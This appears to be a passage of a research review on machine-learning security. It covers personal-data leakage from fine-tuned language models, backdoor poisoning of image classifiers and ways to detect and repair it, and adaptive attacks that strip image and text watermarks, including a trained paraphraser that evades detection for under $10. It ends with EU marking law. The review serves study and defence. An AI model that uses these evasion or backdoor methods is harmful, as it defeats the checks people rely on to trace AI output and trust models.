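*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. Court cases and Enron e-mails are public, so a model may have seen them before fine-tuning. To avoid this, Furukawa and Oprea took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and added conversations with invented personal details. Their attacker knows a person's name and wants that person's e-mail address, city or date of birth.

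Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the medical data raised the share of cases in which the right e-mail address was among the attacker's top 50 guesses from 7.9% to 15.9%. Dates of birth hardly leaked. Fine-tuning Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its public interface raised the e-mail figure from 5.5% to 13.2%. Larger models again leaked more. When the attacker also had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning made no useful difference to how often the right e-mail address was among the top five guesses at 3 billion parameters, but added 4.8 percentage points at 7 billion and 13.8 at 14 billion.

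Furukawa and Oprea had invented the details, so they could also check the scrubbing software's accuracy. It left nearly half of the place names in the text, and it mistook some medicine doses for dates of birth and masked them. The model trained on the scrubbed text put blanks into more than a third of the medical answers that needed personal details, such as help with a letter to a doctor.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, dispute how much of the reported leakage comes from memorization. Anyone who knows an employee's name and the company's usual e-mail format can guess the employee's address. The researchers tested multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each answer the prompt already contained. This overlap averaged 90% for the largest model's correct e-mail guesses and 50% for its incorrect ones. When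 they excluded prompts with a high overlap, success fell to nearly zero in every language.

This is a strong objection to studies that count every correct guess as memorisation. It is weaker against the 2023 extraction result, because an empty prompt contains no hints. For reconstruction, Lukas and colleagues dropped every name that the public GPT-2 already guessed correctly, though fine-tuning may also have made the model better at using hints. The same could be true of the invented e-mail addresses, whose format a model can learn. Luo and colleagues also studied models trained on a huge public web collection, where any one address is a tiny part of the data, so their findings may not apply to a company that fine-tunes on a small private collection.

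### Poisoned pictures that are hard to find or hard to remove

An attacker who can add examples to the training data can exploit memorisation deliberately. Companies train image classifiers on pictures from the open web, where anyone can post. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker posts pictures that contain a small pattern, called the trigger, and arranges for them to be given a chosen label. The trained model behaves normally unless a picture contains the trigger, in which case it gives the attacker's label. This could get a banned image past a content filter.

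Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that researchers had overestimated the threat from poisoned training data by judging defences one at a time. Some defences detect that a model contains a backdoor, and others repair the model without needing to know whether it has one. An attacker has to both avoid detection and survive repair, and they claim that these aims conflict because more poisoned pictures make a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

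They tested this by varying the number of poisoned pictures. The trigger in this experiment was a picture of an apple that covered less than 1% of the image. The last column gives the ROC AUC for telling poisoned models from clean ones.

| Dataset | Poisoned pictures | Attack success | Detection (ROC AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
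| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Five poisoned pictures out of 50,000 were enough for a fairly reliable backdoor that the detector almost never flagged. But a backdoor planted with fewer pictures could be removed with less loss of accuracy. Repairing a CIFAR-10 model with ten poisoned pictures in its training data lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two points when there were 2,000.

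The repair reuses pivotal tuning, the technique behind the pair's watermark for image generators. The defender tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of trusted pictures. The tuning objective favours correct labels and parameters close to the original's, but also internal representations of the pictures that differ as much as possible from the original's. The backdoor tends to disappear because no trusted picture triggers it, while the model keeps the ordinary abilities that those pictures exercise.

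The detector searches for a pattern that makes the suspect model give one particular label while the repaired copy still answers correctly. An older detector, Neural Cleanse, used only the suspect model and often returned a pattern that would fool any classifier, such as one resembling an aeroplane.

Lukas and Kerschbaum counted a model as repaired if the trigger worked at most 5% of the time and accuracy fell by no more than two points. By that standard, their method repaired models poisoned by each of the six published attacks they tried, using 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 (500 pictures) and 2.5% on ImageNet (about 31,000). With the same 500 pictures, the best of four existing defences left one trigger working 64% of the time. Since the detector misses lightly poisoned models, it is sensible for a provider that trains on scraped pictures to repair every model as a precaution and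 accept the small loss of accuracy.

The two researchers also attacked their own defence. One attack split the trigger into eight pieces, put a single piece in each poisoned picture, and later showed the model several pieces at once. It survived repair at least 35% of the time, even when the defender had 5% of the data, but the detector found it easily, consistent with the trade-off. In the other attack, the attacker controlled the whole training process and hid the backdoor in a small random subset of the parameters. This backdoor survived repair at least 75% of the time, with a detection score no higher than 0.66. The trade-off therefore limits attackers who can only add pictures to a dataset, but it gives little protection to a company that downloads a finished model from a stranger.

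Lukas and Kerschbaum call the trade-off fundamental, but they observed it only in the attacks they tried and don't prove that it holds for every attack. They mainly varied the number of poisoned pictures, not the size or position of the trigger, and their main comparison of defences uses one run per result. On ImageNet, they added the backdoor to models that others had already trained on clean data, because training from scratch was too expensive. Repair worked less well on CLIP, a much larger OpenAI model that links pictures with text. With 1% trusted data, it failed against most of the attacks, and removing a backdoor completely could lower accuracy by up to eight points, although the detector still reliably flagged the poisoned models.

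## Tests of image and text watermarks, and whether labelling can be enforced, 2023–2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House they would invest in watermarking AI-generated content. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the experts*, Kerschbaum said a watermark must meet two conditions to improve safety. It must be accessible, meaning that people can test whether content is AI-generated, and the companies would have to decide who may run the test and how. It must also be reliable, meaning that malicious users can't easily remove it, even if they are allowed to test for it.

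Meeting both conditions is hard because someone who can run the test can alter an image and retest it until the mark is gone. In the same year, Zhengyuan Jiang and colleagues published attacks that exploit access to a provider's detector.

Kerschbaum also pointed out that watermarking works only if whoever runs the generator adds the mark. The companies' pledge gave some hope that they would. But he said that a skilled attacker can still remove a watermark, and that after decades of study researchers rely mainly on trial and error. AI might help design more robust marks, though he thought it unclear whether these would be reliable enough for such large companies to use.

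The University of Waterloo's *The promise of watermarking AI content* (2023) adds that watermarks may help label benign uses of AI, since the creator has to cooperate. The statement is the university's, not a quotation from Kerschbaum, but it fits his point about cooperation.

### Image watermarks and the attacker's practice key

Trial and error is a weak way to test a watermark, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose badly. The adaptive attacks in the group's survey of classifier watermarks had the further drawback that someone had to design each one by hand. For the image study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, Lukas and colleagues instead wrote the attacker's aim as a quantity that a computer can maximise. In simplified form it is:

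attacker's score = (how far the test is from finding the mark) + (how similar the picture looks before and after the attack)

The attacker doesn't know the provider's key, so the formula averages this score over all the keys the provider might have chosen. But the researchers found that the attacker needs to practise on only one self-generated key.

In the experiments, the provider used version 2.0 of the open image generator Stable Diffusion. The attacker practised on version 1.1, which was trained for less than a third as many steps. The table shows the detection rate, at a 1% false positive rate, after the best attack on each watermark.

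| Watermark | Where the mark is | Detection rate after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | In the random noise from which the generator builds the picture | 5.2% |
| WDM | In a pattern that a trained network adds | 2.0% |
| DWT | In the picture's frequency components | 0.8% |
| DWT-SVD | In the frequency components, with an extra mathematical step | 1.9% |
| RivaGAN | In a pattern that a trained network adds | 6.3% |

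The test flags 1% of unmarked pictures by design, so a rate of 0.8% means the DWT mark had become useless. With RivaGAN, the provider would still catch about six of every 100 attacked pictures. The attacks caused no visible loss of quality and didn't change standard scores for image quality or for how well a picture matches its prompt. Preparing an attack took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Blurring, cropping, compression and other ordinary damage couldn't remove the marks while preserving the picture.

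DWT, DWT-SVD and RivaGAN were the default choices in Stable Diffusion's own software, so people could readily use them. The result for WDM is weaker evidence because the team added the mark to finished pictures, and the original version might have held up better. Its designers meant providers to train the mark into the generator from the start, which the team estimated could take 150 to 1,000 days on one processor.

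A single practice key was enough for the attack to work, which suggests to Lukas and colleagues that changing the key changes the mark too little. They call this a design flaw. If two keys produced sufficiently different marks, practice on one shouldn't help against the other, even for an attacker who had the provider's own generator.

Their results suggest that better keys would only partly solve the problem. One of their two attacks adds faint noise calculated for each picture. It failed against WDM and RivaGAN, and the researchers think this is because those methods' keys are more random. But their second attack, which compresses and rebuilds the picture, removed both marks after training on a single key. The attacker's and provider's generators in the study were both versions of Stable Diffusion, so it is unclear how much the two can differ before the attacks stop working.

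### How much does secrecy help?

A provider might respond by keeping its watermarking method secret. Lukas and colleagues accept that this stops adaptive attackers until the method leaks. Kerschbaum returned to the value of secrecy in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), written with Lucas Fenaux, a co-author of the image study, and Christopher Srinivasa of the research institute Borealis AI. They studied adversarial examples rather than watermarks, and asked how much a defender loses by revealing something about its defence.

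Their defender runs an image classifier and chooses between an ordinary model and one trained to resist adversarial examples. The attacker prepares altered pictures on a substitute model and sends them to the defender's. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers usually did better when their substitute was of the same kind as the target. For one attack on ImageNet pictures, the defender's model gave these shares of wrong answers:

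| | Defender uses an ordinary model | Defender uses a resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker prepares on an ordinary model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker prepares on a resistant model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that its model is resistant, the attacker prepares on a resistant model too and causes an error rate of 36.41%. A defender that keeps its choice secret can use the ordinary model about 22% of the time, so the attacker doesn't know how to prepare and can cause an error rate of at most 36.07%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point.

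Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on the smaller CIFAR-10 images. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, though they note the usual view that secrecy alone is not enough.

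Keeping a watermarking method secret could help much more than these small gains suggest, because the defender in the study hid only whether its model was resistant, not a whole algorithm. The gains came from unpredictability, since a defender that always makes the same choice has nothing useful to hide. In a watermark, the key is supposed to provide that unpredictability. A provider can replace a leaked key more easily than a leaked method, which is a good reason to put the effort into the key.

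### Rewriting marked text

Secrecy may protect text watermarks even less than image watermarks. *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2025), which Kerschbaum did not co-author, applied the idea of the image study to text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from several plausible ones. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices, so that anyone with the key can later find a statistical pattern in the text.

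One of the four methods they tested, Dist-Shift, uses the key to put some tokens on a "green list" and makes the model favour them. In a sample passage about *Don Quixote*, 163 of 199 tokens (82%) were green. A paraphrase by Llama 2, a small open model, reduced the share to 64%. After the researchers trained the same model to avoid detection, its paraphrase was 51% green.

Their attacker has less access than the one in the image study, knowing the watermarking method but never having seen a marked text from the provider and unable to use the provider's detector. As in the image study, the attacker creates their own keys and marked texts, but here uses them to train a small paraphrasing model.

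When the provider used a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, at least 96.6% of the marked texts escaped detection, whichever of the four watermarks they carried. The attack also worked on a provider's model with 70 billion parameters, using paraphrasing models up to 46 times smaller. Preparing it cost less than $10. These are the results for the larger model and a watermark called Exp:

| How the attacker rewrote the text | Texts that escaped detection |
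|---|---|
| Swapping words, using synonyms or adding contractions | Under 20% |
| Paraphrasing with the ordinary small Llama 2 model | 61.8% |
| Paraphrasing with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 86.1% |
| Paraphrasing with a model trained against a different watermark | 90.9–97.6% |
| Paraphrasing with a model trained against Exp | 97.3% |

As the fourth row shows, an attacker who doesn't know the provider's method can practise on a published one and do about as well, so keeping the method secret adds little protection. Diaa and colleagues suggest that this works because all four watermarks act on individual tokens, so a paraphrase that breaks up one pattern tends to break up the others. UnMarker, a universal attack on image watermarks, is by other researchers at Waterloo, not Kerschbaum.

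The evidence on text quality is less certain than the evidence on detection. The main quality scores came from a language model, and Diaa and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are noisy and may not match human judgement. A second model and several other measures gave similar results, but these were also automatic. In the *Don Quixote* sample, the marked text opens by calling the novel a groundbreaking masterpiece, while the trained model's version opens with "Spain has been blessed with a literary treasure". Both are fluent, but a teacher or editor might find the second overwritten, though that would hardly matter to someone producing spam. The study also left out computer code and question answering.

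Diaa and colleagues also did not test defences designed against their attacks. They suggest training future watermarks on such attacks, which might raise the cost of an attack well above $10. This training may have limits, since Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, no watermark can withstand every attacker. The proof does not rule out watermarks that stop people with little money or skill, the attackers Diaa and colleagues had in mind.

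An imperfect watermark can still catch careless users. More than 80% of the marked texts remained detectable after simple word changes, so a provider could expect to detect most users who copy a chatbot's answer unchanged or swap a few words. Given the GPT-3.5 result, it could expect to detect few users who ask a second chatbot to rephrase the text, which requires no knowledge of watermarks.

### What European law now requires

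Kerschbaum's point about cooperation concerned a voluntary promise, but marking is now a legal duty in the European Union. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that machines can read and detect. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December 2026. It also covers providers based elsewhere if people use their systems' output in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Exceptions include source code, very short outputs and ordinary editing assistance.

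The article requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", in the wording given by *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. None of the watermarks in the two attack papers was robust in the researchers' sense, so a provider could argue that it has done what is feasible even though a determined user can remove its mark. Providers can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission accepts as a way to show that they comply.

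Organisations and professionals who use these systems must separately label deepfakes visibly, and can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor is responsible for it. The AI Act doesn't cover people acting privately. The European Commission gives the example of someone who makes a deepfake for personal purposes and spreads it on social media.

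National authorities can therefore check whether a company marks its output and fine it if it doesn't. Article 50 gives them much less power over a private user who removes the mark, although other laws may cover what that person does with the content. This is an inference from the rules and the attack papers; Kerschbaum did not say it in 2023. It suggests that the law is best at securing the cooperation he called for, and that it can't make the marks hard to remove.

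### A watermark in use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, described how it would comply in *How Claude's text watermark works*, published on 14 August 2026. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several next words would do equally well, the choice depends on a key and the few preceding words instead of a random number. Short passages, exact facts and most computer code therefore contain few choices that can carry the mark.

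The company expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and says it is arguable whether completely rewritten text still counts as AI-generated. That makes sense when a person does the rewriting, but in the attack by Diaa and colleagues another language model does it, so the result is still machine-written. They also tested SynthID-Text and report results consistent with their main findings. They did not test Claude, and Anthropic's version may behave differently, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase and translation among the reasons a mark may be undetectable.

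The same help page addresses Kerschbaum's question of who gets to test. Anthropic limits access to the text detector to approved groups, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that need it to comply with the law. It plans to widen access over time. Limiting access makes it harder for an attacker to practise on the detector, but it also prevents ordinary readers from checking a suspicious text.

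For images and some other files, Claude attaches a signed note about the file's origin instead of a hidden watermark. Anyone can check the note with a free tool, but it isn't reliable because converting the file or taking a screenshot can remove it.

### Are new watermarks facing stronger tests?

Lukas and colleagues wanted designers to test every new watermark against adaptive attacks like theirs. For image watermarks, this had apparently not become normal practice by 2026. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) write that evaluations usually stick to simple distortions and leave out adaptive removal. They tested 32 image watermarks against 34 attacks, including several designed to remove watermarks.

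No method withstood every attack. Many recent watermarks survived moderate compression, blurring and small crops, but rotating the picture by an odd angle defeated many that were otherwise strong. The most damaging attacks used another AI model to regenerate the picture. Marks that providers build into the generation process survived this much better than marks added to a finished picture, and Gaussian Shading and MaXsive did especially well. MaskWM, which Lukas co-authored in 2025, was one of the better methods for finished pictures and also handled rotation better than most.

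WARP uses a stricter standard than the 2024 image study, allowing one false alarm in 10,000 unmarked pictures instead of one in 100. The researchers calculated this rate using the usual assumption of random bits, so the actual rate may differ.

They also tried adding a second watermark over the first. For most methods, applying the same method again erased the original mark. Many newer neural-network methods have no key, so anyone with the software can overwrite a mark this way. Marks made with a key could survive if the second mark used a different key, which supports Lukas and colleagues' emphasis on keys.

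Adding a second mark of the same kind is a simple adaptive attack, because the attacker has to know which method the provider used. Most of WARP's other tests apply a common set of attacks to every watermark. A method that does well in these tests has faced much harder attacks than blurring and compression, but it may still fail against an attacker who has practised on it.
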